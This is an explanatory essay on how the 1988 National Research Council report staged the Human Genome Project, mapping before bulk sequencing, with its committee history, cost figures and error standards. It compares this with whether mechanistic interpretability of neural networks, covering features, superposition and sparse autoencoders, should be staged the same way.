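# The 1988 plan to map the human genome before sequencing it, and whether AI interpretability should be staged the same way

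## Genome maps, DNA sequences and the parts of a neural network

The Human Genome Project was an international effort from 1990 to 2003 to sequence human DNA, which means reading the order of its roughly 3 billion chemical units. Much of its plan goes back to *Mapping and Sequencing the Human Genome*, a February 1988 report by a committee of the US National Research Council, which advises the federal government on science. The report urged biologists to start mapping the genome at once, but to put off sequencing all of it until sequencing became cheaper and to run trial sequencing projects in the meantime.

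Some researchers now want to describe everything that an artificial neural network, the kind of system behind today's AI, represents or computes. This job looks similar to the genome project, but they disagree about whether their methods are good enough to attempt it. How far the genome plan can guide them depends on what counts as a map, a sequence or a part in each field.

### DNA, genes and clones

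DNA is a long molecule of two strands wound around each other. Each strand is a chain of four kinds of unit, called nucleotides or bases, written A, C, G and T. An A on one strand always pairs with a T on the other, and a C with a G, so the order on one strand determines the order on the other. An organism's genome is all of its DNA. Human DNA comes in chromosomes, each containing one unbroken molecule. The 24 kinds of chromosome (22 numbered ones, plus X and Y) range from about 50 million to about 250 million nucleotides long. The committee estimated that printing the full human sequence would take nearly a million pages.

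Genes are the working stretches. A typical gene holds the recipe for one protein, in groups of three nucleotides that each stand for one building block. Genes vary enormously in size: the one for beta-globin, part of the molecule that carries oxygen in the blood, has about 1,500 nucleotides, and the one behind Duchenne muscular dystrophy has more than 2 million. Most human genes also contain long interruptions, which the cell cuts out before it makes the protein. The committee estimated that less than 5 percent of the genome codes for protein at all. (It also assumed about 100,000 genes, which turned out to be several times too many.)

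Biologists in the 1980s could not read a chromosome from end to end, so they worked on fragments. To make enough copies of a fragment to study, they spliced it into a carrier molecule and put the carrier into a bacterium or yeast cell, which copied the fragment along with its own DNA. A fragment copied this way is called a clone. Laboratories can store clones, mail them to colleagues and sequence them. Carriers of the mid-1980s usually held 30,000 to 40,000 nucleotides, according to *The Human Genome Project*, Cook-Deegan's history of how the project won its funding. At 40,000 nucleotides each, it takes 75,000 clones laid end to end to cover the genome once, and biologists have to work out their order.

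### Two kinds of map

A genome map shows the order of landmarks along the chromosomes. Geneticists make one kind, a *genetic linkage map*, by studying families. Everyone has two copies of each chromosome, one from each parent. When the body makes a sperm or an egg, the two copies swap segments, and the new cell receives a single chromosome with parts of both. The closer together two sites are, the more likely they are to be inherited together, so geneticists can estimate the distance between them by counting how often they separate.

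Genetic linkage maps give distances in centimorgans. Suppose a parent has two markers on a chromosome, with the long version of both on one copy and the short version of both on the other. If the markers are 1 centimorgan apart, about 99 in 100 of the parent's sperm or egg cells will carry two long versions or two short ones, and about 1 in 100 will carry one of each. Averaged over the human genome, 1 centimorgan corresponds to about 1 million nucleotides, but the ratio varies a good deal because the two copies swap segments more often in some regions than in others, and at different rates in men and women.

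This method can find a gene when nobody knows what the gene does. In 1983 geneticists located a marker that is inherited along with Huntington's disease in affected families. The marker showed roughly where the gene was, but Cook-Deegan notes that seven years of intensive work failed to find the gene itself. He argues that researchers could have studied the region's DNA directly if it had already been stored as ordered clones.

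Ordered clones are one form of *physical map*, which arranges landmarks or fragments by their position on the chromosome and measures distance in nucleotides. Biologists make clones that overlap, then use the overlaps to infer their order. Suppose an enzyme that cuts DNA at particular short sequences chops clone 1 into pieces 2, 5 and 9 thousand nucleotides long, clone 2 into pieces of 5, 9 and 4 thousand, and clone 3 into pieces of 4 and 7 thousand. Clones 1 and 2 share two lengths, clones 2 and 3 share one, and clones 1 and 3 share none. The likely order is 1, 2, 3 (or 3, 2, 1, since the lengths alone do not give the direction). Biologists call the set of lengths a fingerprint, and by 1988 several groups were ordering large numbers of yeast, bacterial and worm clones this way. The matching tends to go quickly at first, then slow down. Some stretches of DNA do not grow in the microbe, and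 some fingerprints are not distinctive enough to tell apart, so the map ends up as separate groups of ordered clones with gaps between them.

### Resolution and connectivity

Those gaps illustrate a trade-off between resolution and connectivity, which the National Research Council committee expected to dominate the physical mapping. Resolution is a map's level of detail, and connectivity is the extent to which it joins up into one overview. A book of street plans for every city in a state has high resolution but low connectivity, and a single sheet showing the whole state at the same scale would be too big to use.

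The committee compared the task to that of a mapmaker who has only two sources for the United States, satellite pictures that each cover several states and local property surveys. The pictures overlap, so they give a complete but coarse map. The surveys are detailed but cover tiny patches. Relating the two is the hard part. The mapmaker could join surveys together until they cover an area large enough to recognise in a satellite picture, but errors would build up, and every lake or desert would leave a gap.

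In 1988, the coarse maps of the genome showed the bands on stained chromosomes under a light microscope, which located features to within about 10 million nucleotides. The fine maps showed enzyme cutting sites, at a scale of about 10,000 nucleotides. New ways of handling very large DNA fragments had only just begun to close the thousandfold gap between them. The committee thought the only strong remedy was a series of methods at intermediate scales.

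The sequence is also a physical map, with the highest possible resolution because its landmarks are individual nucleotides. But a biologist who sequenced random fragments with the methods of the time would get runs of perhaps 200 to 600 nucleotides with millions of gaps between them, and would still need a way to join them. Whether this required a clone map became a serious dispute ten years later. Coarser maps also remain useful after sequencing. The committee observed that people who study fully sequenced viruses keep a map within reach all day and look at the sequence less often.

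### Features, superposition and circuits

A neural network is a very large calculation. It takes in text or an image as a list of numbers and transforms the list through a series of layers to produce a prediction, such as the next word. Each step uses fixed numbers called weights, which are set during training. The intermediate results are called activations. In the simplest picture, each entry in a layer's list belongs to one unit, called a neuron. An engineer can print out every weight and activation, but the printout does not explain what the network is doing, because the engineer designed only the training procedure.

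*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines mechanistic interpretability as the study of a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) repeats a comparison by Chris Olah, one of the field's founders, who likened this work to recovering the logic of a computer program from its compiled form, which machines run but people can hardly read.

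Researchers first look for features, which are properties of the input or of the computation that the network represents internally, such as the presence of a curve in an image. A circuit is a group of features or components, and the connections between them, that together do some job. For example, curve detectors in image models feed into later neurons that respond to more complicated shapes.

In some image models, many features have their own neuron, but this seems to be rare in language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for the names of cities in one context and for dates, pieces of program code or other proper names in others. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that first came out in 2024, extracted features with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations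 as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. For 82 percent of the extracted features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

The usual explanation is superposition: the network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features have to share. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced the effect in a network small enough to draw. They gave it five features and only two numbers in which to store them. Each feature then corresponds to an arrow $W_i$ on a flat sheet, and the activation is the sum of the arrows, each scaled by the strength $x_i$ of its feature:

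$$h = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + x_3 W_3 + x_4 W_4 + x_5 W_5$$

When most features were present most of the time, the trained network stored only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90 percent, it stored all five, in a pentagon.

Neighbouring arrows in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31, the cosine of 72 degrees, on each neighbour. A simple threshold can remove this interference as long as few features are present at once. Larger networks can fit many more features with little interference. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* arrows at exact right angles, but the number that fit at nearly right angles grows exponentially with *n*. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes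 the resulting regime as one where far fewer features are active at any moment than there are neurons, and there are far fewer neurons than features in total.

All this is clear in the toy model, but Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which neurons came to respond to unrelated things even though there were enough neurons for each thing to have its own.

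### Known units and disputed units

Researchers have to divide a network into parts before they can list them. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, split the work into three steps: decompose the network, describe what each component does, and test the description. If a test fails, either the description or the decomposition may be wrong. Elhage and colleagues give a simpler reason to decompose a network, which is that nobody can keep a whole model in mind at once.

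Sharkey and colleagues find none of the architecture's ready-made parts satisfactory. Single neurons respond to unrelated things, as do attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. Whole layers are too coarse, and some representations may span several of them.

Biologists in 1988 did not have this problem, because they knew the units of DNA. Every laboratory used the same four, and every position in the genome held one of them, so anyone could say what a finished sequence would be. The function of most of the sequence was unknown, and the committee acknowledged that even a complete sequence would not by itself explain human biology.

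Researchers disagree about which units of a neural network are the right ones to analyse. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds that they use "feature" to mean a single neuron, a direction in the space of activations, an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary or a node in a circuit, and attributes this to "genuine disagreement about the right level of analysis". *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) argues for another candidate, products of a role and whatever fills it (roughly, "subject of the sentence" combined with "dog"), and warns that an analysis built on the wrong units is bound to fail. More cautiously, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis to test each time, since single neurons are sometimes the right unit.

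*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines ideal units as unique, complete and impossible to break down further. Nucleotides easily meet these conditions for the purpose of writing out a genome. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary might contain six entries, one for each colour and each shape. A larger one might contain nine, including "blue square", because training rewards describing an input with one active entry instead of two. Both dictionaries fit the same activations. In a real language model, Leask and colleagues found an entry for "Einstein" that could be broken down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others, as if a G were sometimes part A and part T. They are unsure whether a network has any ideal set of units.

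A fair objection to this contrast is that a network's weights are a bottom level as definite as nucleotides, and its developers have a perfect copy of them as soon as training ends. In that sense the network is already sequenced, and researchers lack something closer to knowledge of where the genes are and what they do. I think the objection is right, but it leaves out that biologists also had help with that step.

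Protein-coding stretches of DNA have recognisable signs in the raw sequence, such as long runs without a "stop" signal, and the committee expected computer programs to use these signs to find virtually all genes. Nobody has found comparable signs in a neural network's weights. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that individual parameters often don't correspond to any meaningful function.

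A complete characterization is an account of all the parts of a system. For a genome, that is the full sequence, but it is contested for a neural network, where it could mean all the features or all the mechanisms. Researchers in both fields have to decide when to begin the full job. They can start immediately or stage the work, which means postponing full production until their methods meet a stated standard of cost or quality. In 1988, the National Research Council committee wanted to postpone only bulk sequencing, the large-scale production of sequence for the whole genome. It wanted pilot projects, limited attempts at the real task that test methods and expose problems, to begin immediately without waiting for finished maps, and it opposed any central plan to work from coarse to fine. Its standard covered cost, speed and accuracy, since biologists already knew what they would be producing.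 A standard for neural networks would also have to cover whether researchers have identified the right parts.

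## How a divided committee reached agreement, 1986 to 1988

The idea of a large project to sequence the human genome came partly from an attempt to win back a donation. Cook-Deegan writes that the University of California accepted $36 million for a telescope, then returned it when another foundation offered to pay for the whole telescope. Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist who ran the university's Santa Cruz campus, wanted a project grand enough to recover the money, and late in 1984 he settled on an institute that would sequence the genome. The experts he invited to a workshop in May 1985 liked the idea, but they also wanted a genetic linkage map and a physical map, and they thought early sequencing work should focus on automation. No donor came forward to fund the institute.

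Walter Gilbert, a Harvard Nobel laureate who had co-invented one of the first sequencing methods, became the idea's main promoter. Charles DeLisi, head of health and environmental research at the Department of Energy, made a second proposal. The department had long studied how radiation affects DNA. DeLisi's colleague David Smith warned him in December 1985 that biologists would call the project drudgery and argue that small groups choosing their own targets were more efficient. DeLisi replied that some drudgery was unavoidable, and that the choice was whether to spread it over 30 years or compress it into 10.

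The dispute became public at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, in New York, in June 1986. Gilbert said that biologists were sequencing about 2 million bases a year, a rate at which the human genome would take roughly a thousand years. He proposed a dedicated effort of 30,000 person-years and put the price at $1 per base, or about $3 billion. The figure alarmed the audience, who feared for their own research funding. David Botstein, a geneticist who had helped devise the modern method of genetic linkage mapping, said that if Lewis and Clark had mapped the American West a millimetre at a time, they would still be somewhere in North Dakota. The audience applauded when he said he could accept the goal but did not want biologists to become "indentured" to it.

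Some of the opponents had a scientific objection as well as a financial one. Cook-Deegan's *The Gene Wars* (1994) describes a meeting that October at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research. David Baltimore, another Nobel laureate, said there that he would give a proposal to sequence the genome a mediocre score at best. He argued that the lack of a global genetic map held research back, whereas a shortage of sequence rarely did. Renato Dulbecco, who wanted the sequence as a tool for studying cancer, answered that many small projects would cost far more in total than one organised programme. Botstein conceded that they would cost more, but thought they would also teach biologists much more than the sequence alone.

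### A plan in two phases

A compromise was already taking shape in May 1986, a month before the Cold Spring Harbor meeting, when DeLisi split his own plan into two phases. The first, lasting five or six years, would produce a physical map, faster sequencing machines and better software. The second, sequencing the mapped clones, would depend on the success of the first.

A similar plan emerged in July from a forum on the NIH campus held by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large medical charity. Phase one would be genetic linkage mapping, physical mapping and work on sequencing and computing methods. Biologists would then reassess. Phase two would start with genes and other regions of interest, whether or not it aimed at the whole genome. Leroy Hood, whose laboratory at the California Institute of Technology had built an automated sequencing machine, told the forum that massive sequencing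 was premature.

The two plans differed mainly over genetic linkage maps. The Hughes institute had been paying for one since 1980, while the Department of Energy's plan hardly mentioned them. When Smith presented the department's plan, the forum's chairman, the British geneticist Walter Bodmer, interrupted to complain about this.

The department's outside advisers, a panel of 14 that included Hood, Dulbecco and Sinsheimer, set out a fuller version in April 1987. Their report, the Health and Environmental Research Advisory Committee's *Report on the Human Genome Initiative* (1987), put a physical map among the goals for the first five to seven years and made the full sequence the long-term goal. They justified the order by cost. Reading both strands of the DNA to check accuracy means reading 6 billion bases. That would cost $6 billion at the $1 per base that commercial laboratories charged,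 $1 billion at the 17 cents expected of new Japanese machines, and $60 million if automation cut the price to 1 cent. None of these figures included the cost of isolating and ordering the fragments.

The panel wanted sequencing to continue in the meantime. The first five years of its plan included sequencing selected regions. By the end of 1995, it hoped to have an essentially complete sequence of at least one chromosome and the capacity to read 10 million bases a day, a rate at which one pass through the genome would take 300 days. The coordinated effort to sequence the whole genome would start once speed, error rate and cost were "appropriate", but the panel did not define that in numbers.

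By spring 1987 there was wide agreement on the order of work, even between institutions that distrusted each other. The open questions were how much to spend, who would be in charge, and whether the money would go to a few big centres or to many ordinary laboratories. The Department of Energy's panel wanted strong central control under that department. Cook-Deegan later found that at least half of the panel's members had reservations about this but went along because NIH seemed to be doing nothing.

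### Hearing from the bench first

The National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, approved its own study in September 1986. James Wyngaarden, then director of NIH, told Midura in *Interview with Dr. James Wyngaarden* (2006) that his agency had requested it. But Cook-Deegan, who copied planning documents from the period, says the study came from the Academy's own biology board, with money from a private foundation. His version is probably safer. He also stresses that most biologists disliked the Department of Energy's proposal, and that a negative or even lukewarm verdict from the Academy would probably have stalled the idea for several years.

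The Council chose Bruce Alberts, a biochemist at the University of California, San Francisco, as chairman. Alberts told Gitschier in *Scientist Citizen* (2012) that the staff said they wanted somebody who had never thought about the problem. He suspects the real reason was his 1985 editorial in the journal *Cell*, which defended small science in biology. With him as chairman, nobody could say the committee had favoured big projects from the start.

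The members disagreed sharply. Gilbert was the strongest advocate. Alberts remembers three others as strongly in favour: James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, Sydney Brenner and Daniel Nathans. Botstein and Shirley Tilghman, a molecular biologist, spoke against the project. According to Olson (2017), in *A Behind-the-Scenes Story of Precision Medicine*, some sceptics feared for their grants, some disliked big science on principle, some doubted that the job was feasible, and some doubted that anyone could use the data.

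Alberts and the study director, John Burris, decided to delay discussing recommendations for as long as possible because they expected only argument if the committee began there. At the first meeting, in December 1986, the committee surveyed what various agencies and countries were doing. In January 1987 it heard from people who mapped and sequenced DNA for a living. Alberts thought that some senior members could make the project look easy on paper. He knew that temptation from graduate school, where he had spent two years on an ingenious scheme to crack the genetic code before discovering that one of its basic steps did not work.

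Maynard Olson of Washington University in St Louis, one of the January speakers, had spent seven years mapping the yeast genome before publishing his first paper on it. He told the committee that methods were improving but a huge gap remained between the vision and the technology. During a coffee break at a later meeting, somebody asked which members had ever sequenced a thousand bases of DNA. Olson and Tilghman had. Botstein said he had too, based on a yeast gene 1,170 bases long, though his paper on it had two other authors. Olson estimated that the committee members, who were planning to sequence billions of bases, had sequenced a few thousand between them.

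### Gilbert leaves and Olson arrives

In February 1987 Gilbert announced that he would found a company to map and sequence the genome privately, and he resigned from the committee because of the conflict of interest. Olson took his place. Olson remembers Burris telephoning him shortly after the resignation, and Cook-Deegan's earlier history also has him filling Gilbert's slot, but *The Gene Wars* puts the appointment just before the resignation. Several members had found Gilbert so assertive that he provoked a backlash, and everyone agrees that once he left, the sceptics could redesign the project without seeming to give in to him. Alberts later called Olson's appointment his own major contribution to the committee.

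Olson had trained as a chemist. In NHGRI's oral history *Maynard Olson* (2017), he recalls coming to biology convinced that biologists needed "immensely more powerful methods" before they could learn much about how cells work. He proposed that the committee apply a test based on this view. A project would count as genome research only if it promised to improve some measure of scale by a factor of three to ten. The measure could be the length of DNA a laboratory could handle, the resolution of a map, speed, cost or accuracy.

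Under this test, a laboratory could get genome money to order clones across a region five times longer than anyone had managed, but would have to apply for an ordinary grant to sequence one more gene in the usual way. Excluding routine work answered the complaint about drudgery, and supporters got a steady series of larger projects. The test also spared the committee from choosing between improving methods and doing real mapping and sequencing, because Olson expected the improvements to come from attempting jobs that were only just possible.

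Olson had to answer two opposite objections. Some members portrayed the full sequence as too hard to attempt yet, and others as too easy to need a special project. Olson told them that simply scaling up the technology of 1987 would fail, but that better techniques would probably arrive before large-scale sequencing began. He dictated a statement saying so to Burris over the telephone, and it went word for word into the committee's recommendations. He also credits the committee's more diplomatic members, including Nathans, with the phrase "special effort", which sounded less threatening than "big project" or "crash program". The decision to include yeast, worms and other laboratory organisms won over many biologists who worked on them.

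Recollections differ on when the committee agreed. Cook-Deegan says the sceptics had been converted by the end of the March 1987 meeting. Alberts says that he and Burris did not ask whether there should be a project until almost the last meeting, when the background chapters already existed and everyone could say yes. (He also remembers a condition that bulk sequencing should wait until it cost less than 50 cents a base.) Olson describes a gradual shift that no single argument brought about. These accounts are consistent if the members had mostly made up their minds in March and Alberts put off asking the formal question until he was sure of the answer.

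### The $200 million

The committee recommended spending $200 million a year for 15 years, or $3 billion in total. The members did not calculate that total from an estimate of $1 per base, although many people thought they had.

Botstein led a small group that drew up three options, for $50 million, $100 million and $200 million a year. The cheapest would finish in 2025 and the most expensive in 2000. Cook-Deegan reports that the group relied mainly on how many people in how many laboratories each budget could support. Watson objected that members would pick the middle option to seem reasonable, so he added a fourth, for $500 million. The members then spoke in turn. In the first round they all supported a dedicated effort, and in the second they settled near $200 million, which Watson's addition had changed from the highest option to a middle one.

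In Olson's account, Watson also supplied the reasoning, which was political. Critics would say that a 10-year project was behind schedule almost as soon as it started, while asking for 20 years would make the whole idea look premature. Anything above $200 million a year would be an easy target in budget reviews, and with anything less "there will not be anything in Illinois". The other members were baffled until they saw his point. A few states with many strong laboratories would absorb most of a small budget, and Congress would be keener on a project that also reached places like Illinois. Olson says that the committee had no idea what a base would cost, because it was counting on technology that nobody had invented yet.

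In a panel discussion recorded by NHGRI, the US National Human Genome Research Institute, Watson explains how he first became interested in the project in 1986. He recalls hearing Gilbert's price of $1 per base and realising that $3 billion over 15 years was a small share of the NIH budget. He was not describing how the committee chose its figure a year later. Olson wrote 30 years after the event and Cook-Deegan much closer to it, and neither describes the committee multiplying a price by a number of bases.

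The energy panel had reached the same $200 million a few weeks earlier, but not independently. On 6 February 1987 its members were discussing what they could do with $20 million to $40 million a year when Hood arrived late with handwritten notes for a programme costing $200 million to $300 million. After a shocked silence, they settled on $200 million. Hood also sat on the National Research Council committee and advised Congress's Office of Technology Assessment on its own estimate, which rose to $228 million by the fifth year. Cook-Deegan thinks the three estimates agreed partly because the same few people made them.

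### Congress and the lead agency

The committee released its report on 11 February 1988. The next day, the Los Angeles Times' *$3-Billion Effort to Map Every Human Gene Sought* presented the project as a rival to the superconducting super collider, a $4.4 billion particle accelerator that physicists wanted. When asked which deserved priority, Alberts said that this was not for biologists to judge. His committee pointed out that $200 million would add only 3 percent to federal spending on biological research, and insisted that the money should not come from existing projects.

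Congress had begun to fund genome research before it saw the report. In December 1987 it gave NIH $17.2 million for the work, and the Department of Energy already had its own programme. The report gave legislators and NIH a plan and a target. In March 1988, William Natcher, who chaired the House subcommittee that funded NIH, asked Wyngaarden how a request for $28 million fitted with the recommended $200 million. This let Wyngaarden say that larger requests would follow. The NIH genome budget reached $59.5 million in 1990, far short of the committee's figure.

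Baltimore's change of mind shows how far opinion moved. The Scientist's *NAS Report* noted that he used part of a keynote address to urge caution in the month the committee's report was released. About two weeks after the release, he chaired the meeting that Wyngaarden had called to plan the NIH programme, and the meeting's advice closely followed the committee's. In March 1989, Time magazine reported that Baltimore now approved of the project, and it credited the committee's report with having "turned the tide". Botstein, who had helped write the report, told the magazine that biologists should be ready to slap the project down if it became a monster.

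The committee's advice on management failed. The members recommended a single lead agency but did not say which one. Wyngaarden recalls that some thought the Department of Energy was better at running large projects, while others expected Congress to fund health research more readily. Cook-Deegan notes that the committee never held a meeting on the subject and tried to settle it in last-minute telephone calls. A former head of a science agency who reviewed the draft was appalled, and the committee rewrote the section.

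The recommendation for a lead agency also came too late, because both agencies already had budgets, advisers and allies in Congress. A lead agency could not have led without control of the other's money, and giving it that control would have meant dismantling one of the programmes. Alberts had made the committee listen to people with direct experience of the science before it recommended anything, but the committee made no comparable study of how the agencies worked. Congress ignored the recommendation. The Senate voted 88 to 1 for a bill to coordinate the work, and in autumn 1988 the two agencies signed an agreement to cooperate, largely to keep the House from passing the bill.

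## What the 1988 report recommended

The committee's scientific advice had more effect than its advice on management. The National Research Council report set out three options for sequencing. The government could immediately set up one or a few large centres to sequence the genome with existing methods. It could pay for better methods and for pilot projects, such as an attempt to sequence 1 million nucleotides in a year. Or it could make no special effort and let the sequence accumulate from ordinary research.

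The members ruled out relying on ordinary research because they did not expect it to produce the full sequence within 20 years, if ever. They gave no calculation to support this. The main data banks were adding about 7 million nucleotides a year from all species. At that rate, 3 billion would take more than 400 years, but the rate was rising quickly and nobody knew how far it would rise. The members also ruled out large centres, giving figures to show that sequencing was still too slow and expensive. The remaining option was to improve methods and run pilot projects.

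### What a nucleotide cost

Most laboratories sequenced DNA by copying it. A worker copied the same fragment in four test tubes, each also containing a few faulty nucleotides of one kind. The copy stopped wherever a faulty nucleotide went in. If the full copy reads GATCA, the tube with faulty As yields chains of 2 and 5 nucleotides, and the tube with faulty Ts yields chains of 3. The worker then ran the contents of all four tubes side by side through a gel, which sorts chains by length, and read the order of the nucleotides from the bands.

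A gel could separate chains of up to 250 to 500 nucleotides, and laboratories had to read each stretch about three times to be sure of it. The committee thought the human genome would take hundreds of millions of such readings, though its own figures imply 18 million to 36 million. The main expense was preparing the DNA, not reading the gels. Workers spent most of their time isolating the DNA and recopying it in pieces small enough to read, and nobody had automated those steps.

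A skilled worker in a well-equipped laboratory sequenced between 50,000 and 100,000 nucleotides a year. The higher figure came from the biotechnology company Genentech, and no laboratory had sustained it. One worker cost about $100,000 a year, including supplies and overhead, so each nucleotide cost $1 to $2. At best, the genome would take 30,000 person-years and $3 billion. The committee saw these figures as a reason to wait. Cook-Deegan recounts in *Early Skirmishes*, a chapter of *The Gene Wars*, that Gilbert had used the same figures to argue for a crash effort. The committee also wanted to sequence DNA from other species for comparison, which would bring the total to nearly 6 billion nucleotides and at least $6 billion.

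The committee sketched a project of three five-year periods. In each period, laboratories would take on mapping and sequencing jobs five times as complex as those in the previous one, for the same money. Applying those gains to the 1987 costs gives the following prices, which are not in the report.

| | Nucleotides per worker per year | Price per nucleotide | Person-years for 3 billion | Cost for 3 billion |
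|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods of 1987 | 50,000 to 100,000 | $1 to $2 | 30,000 to 60,000 | $3 billion to $6 billion |
| After one fivefold gain | 250,000 to 500,000 | 20 to 40 cents | 6,000 to 12,000 | $600 million to $1.2 billion |
| After two fivefold gains | 1.25 million to 2.5 million | 4 to 8 cents | 1,200 to 2,400 | $120 million to $240 million |

The committee considered two fivefold gains ambitious, because laboratories would have to speed up every step. If reading the gels takes a quarter of the work, for example, a machine that reads them ten times faster saves less than a quarter of the cost.

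Several groups were already working on parts of the problem. The California Institute of Technology and the chemical company DuPont were replacing radioactive labels with coloured fluorescent ones that a machine could read, aiming for 15,000 nucleotides a day. A Japanese consortium was building a production line that it hoped would sequence 1 million a day at about 20 cents each, not counting the substantial cost of preparing the DNA. The committee did not favour either approach. It also thought someone should look for a fundamentally different way to read DNA, which hardly anyone was doing.

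### Work to begin immediately

Genetic linkage mapping was the most mature technique, so the committee wanted to pursue it first. It asked for a map with markers an average of 1 centimorgan apart, and expected the work to take several years and cost about $40 million. A map published in 1987 had an average spacing of about 10 centimorgans. To improve on it, geneticists would have to find a few thousand new markers and trace them through three generations of a larger set of families.

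Such a map would change the search for disease genes. Geneticists usually began with whatever markers they had, and when one was weakly linked to a disease, they had to develop new markers nearby, which took a lot of work. With a map of 3,000 evenly spaced markers, they could start by testing 150 that were about 20 centimorgans apart, so the gene would lie within about 10 centimorgans of one of them. They could then use the map's other markers in that region to narrow the search to about 1 million nucleotides.

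Physical mapping had further to go. The largest genome with a complete physical map was that of the bacterium *E. coli*, 1/640 the size of the human genome. The committee hoped for a complete set of ordered human clones within 10 years. It expected the last 10 to 15 percent of the clones to cost as much to isolate as all the others. Several laboratories had grown fragments of human DNA up to 500,000 nucleotides long in yeast, ten times the length that bacteria could carry. With these longer fragments, biologists would have about a tenth as many clones to put in order.

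The members wanted to pay for real mapping on a substantial scale while these methods were still changing, rather than wait for biologists to perfect them. In their experience, many approaches that look ideal in theory fail for reasons nobody can foresee, and people invent better tools when they face practical problems every day.

The committee applied the same reasoning to sequencing. Each pilot project would aim to sequence about 1 million nucleotides in one unbroken stretch. The record for human DNA was 150,000, from the region of the growth hormone gene. At 1987 rates, a pilot would occupy 10 to 20 workers for a year and cost $1 million to $2 million, at most 1 percent of the proposed annual budget. It could expose problems that rarely arise in small projects. For example, human DNA is full of repeated sequences, so two fragments that seem to overlap may come from different places. Some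 stretches might not grow in microbes, and computer programs might misidentify genes. A pilot would also show which step was holding up the rest, which the committee suspected was recopying the DNA in small pieces.

The committee gave early priority to sequencing yeast, a nematode worm and the fruit fly, whose genomes it estimated at 0.5, 2 and 3 percent of the size of the human genome. Olson points out that these organisms added too little DNA to determine whether the project succeeded. The mouse was a much bigger commitment because its genome is as large as the human one and accounts for most of the increase in DNA to be sequenced, from 3 billion nucleotides to 6 billion.

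Biologists needed these species to make sense of human DNA. They can alter a gene in a mouse or a fly and see what happens. They can also look for DNA that has stayed the same across species. Mice and humans have been diverging for about 70 million years, long enough for random changes to scramble most sequences that do nothing important, so the stretches that still match probably have a function. Biologists compared 3,500 nucleotides from a region that controls one fruit fly gene with the same region in another fly species and found more than 50 short blocks that had stayed the same.

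The committee advised against large production centres for now. It preferred about 10 medium-sized centres, each with 30 to 100 people from several research groups, alongside many smaller laboratories. Small laboratories had produced nearly all the important new methods in biology, and competition between centres would show funders where to send more money. In each of the first five years, the $200 million budget might pay for 1,200 people ($120 million), buildings and equipment ($55 million), and shared services such as a data centre and a store of clones ($25 million).

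### Errors and outside checks

The committee set the highest acceptable error rate for the first version of the sequence at about 0.1 percent, or one wrong nucleotide in 1,000. Most careful workers could achieve this. A few reached 0.02 percent by paying attention to nearly every nucleotide, which slowed them down.

The protein-coding parts of human genes come in pieces of about 200 nucleotides, called exons. With one error in every 1,000 nucleotides, about one exon in five would contain an error. The committee estimated that an average gene has about 1,000 coding nucleotides, so it would contain about one error. Most sequencing errors add or drop a nucleotide, which does more damage than swapping one for another because cells read coding DNA in groups of three. If a laboratory drops the second letter of CAT GAC TTC, the remaining letters read CTG ACT TC. Every group from that point on is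 wrong, and a computer program may no longer recognise the stretch as part of a gene.

The members found this tolerable because most errors would fall outside the coding regions, programs would catch some of the others, and researchers who cared about a particular gene would eventually correct the rest. The members also compared the error rate with natural variation, which they estimated at about 1 percent of positions between a person's two copies of each chromosome. The true figure is closer to 0.1 percent, so errors at the permitted rate would be about as common as real differences. The standard made sense for a first version whose users would recheck the parts they needed, but it was too loose for studying how people differ.

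The committee also suggested that an outside group, modelled on the federal Bureau of Standards, check the sequencing laboratories' work by re-sequencing a small part of what each one submitted. Ideally the group would use a different method, since repeating the original one could reproduce its mistakes. For example, it could work out from a submitted sequence where a particular enzyme should cut the DNA, then cut the real DNA and compare the lengths of the pieces with the predicted lengths.

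The enzyme test would expose a stretch that a laboratory had assembled in the wrong order. It would miss most single-letter errors, because an enzyme that recognises a six-letter sequence cuts only about once every 4,000 nucleotides. The checkers would therefore also need to re-sequence samples.

### "Map first, sequence later"

Press accounts simplified the plan in opposite directions. The Scientist ran the headline "Full Speed Ahead On Human Gene Sequencing". A year later, Time's *The Gene Hunt* described a project that would first map and interpret important regions, then read the whole genome once better technology arrived. Time's account is more accurate, but it leaves out the pilot projects and suggests a fixed order of work that the committee rejected.

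In its chapter on mapping, the committee opposed "a centrally imposed plan to proceed from lower to higher resolution". It gave the example of proposals to complete the whole physical map before starting any pilot sequencing. It wanted researchers to do detailed work on whichever regions interested them most. It also wanted the different kinds of mapping to happen in parallel, because each helps with the others. For instance, markers from a linkage map can put large clones in order, and a physical map makes it easier to add markers to the linkage map.

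The committee expected laboratories to sequence from ordered clones, because it thought that random fragments would leave too many gaps. But a laboratory could start on any stretch of chromosome as soon as the clones for that stretch were in order, even if most of the genome was still unmapped.

The committee recommended delaying bulk sequencing and wrote that the decision to start would depend on how fast new sequencing methods developed. It also wanted to wait until technical improvements made large-scale sequencing "appropriate" and an adequate system of quality control was in place. The committee named no price at which to begin, and the limit of 50 cents a nucleotide that Alberts remembers does not appear in the published report. That limit would have been lenient, since a single fivefold improvement would bring the price down to 20 to 40 cents. At 50 cents, the human sequence alone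 would cost $1.5 billion, half of the project's budget.

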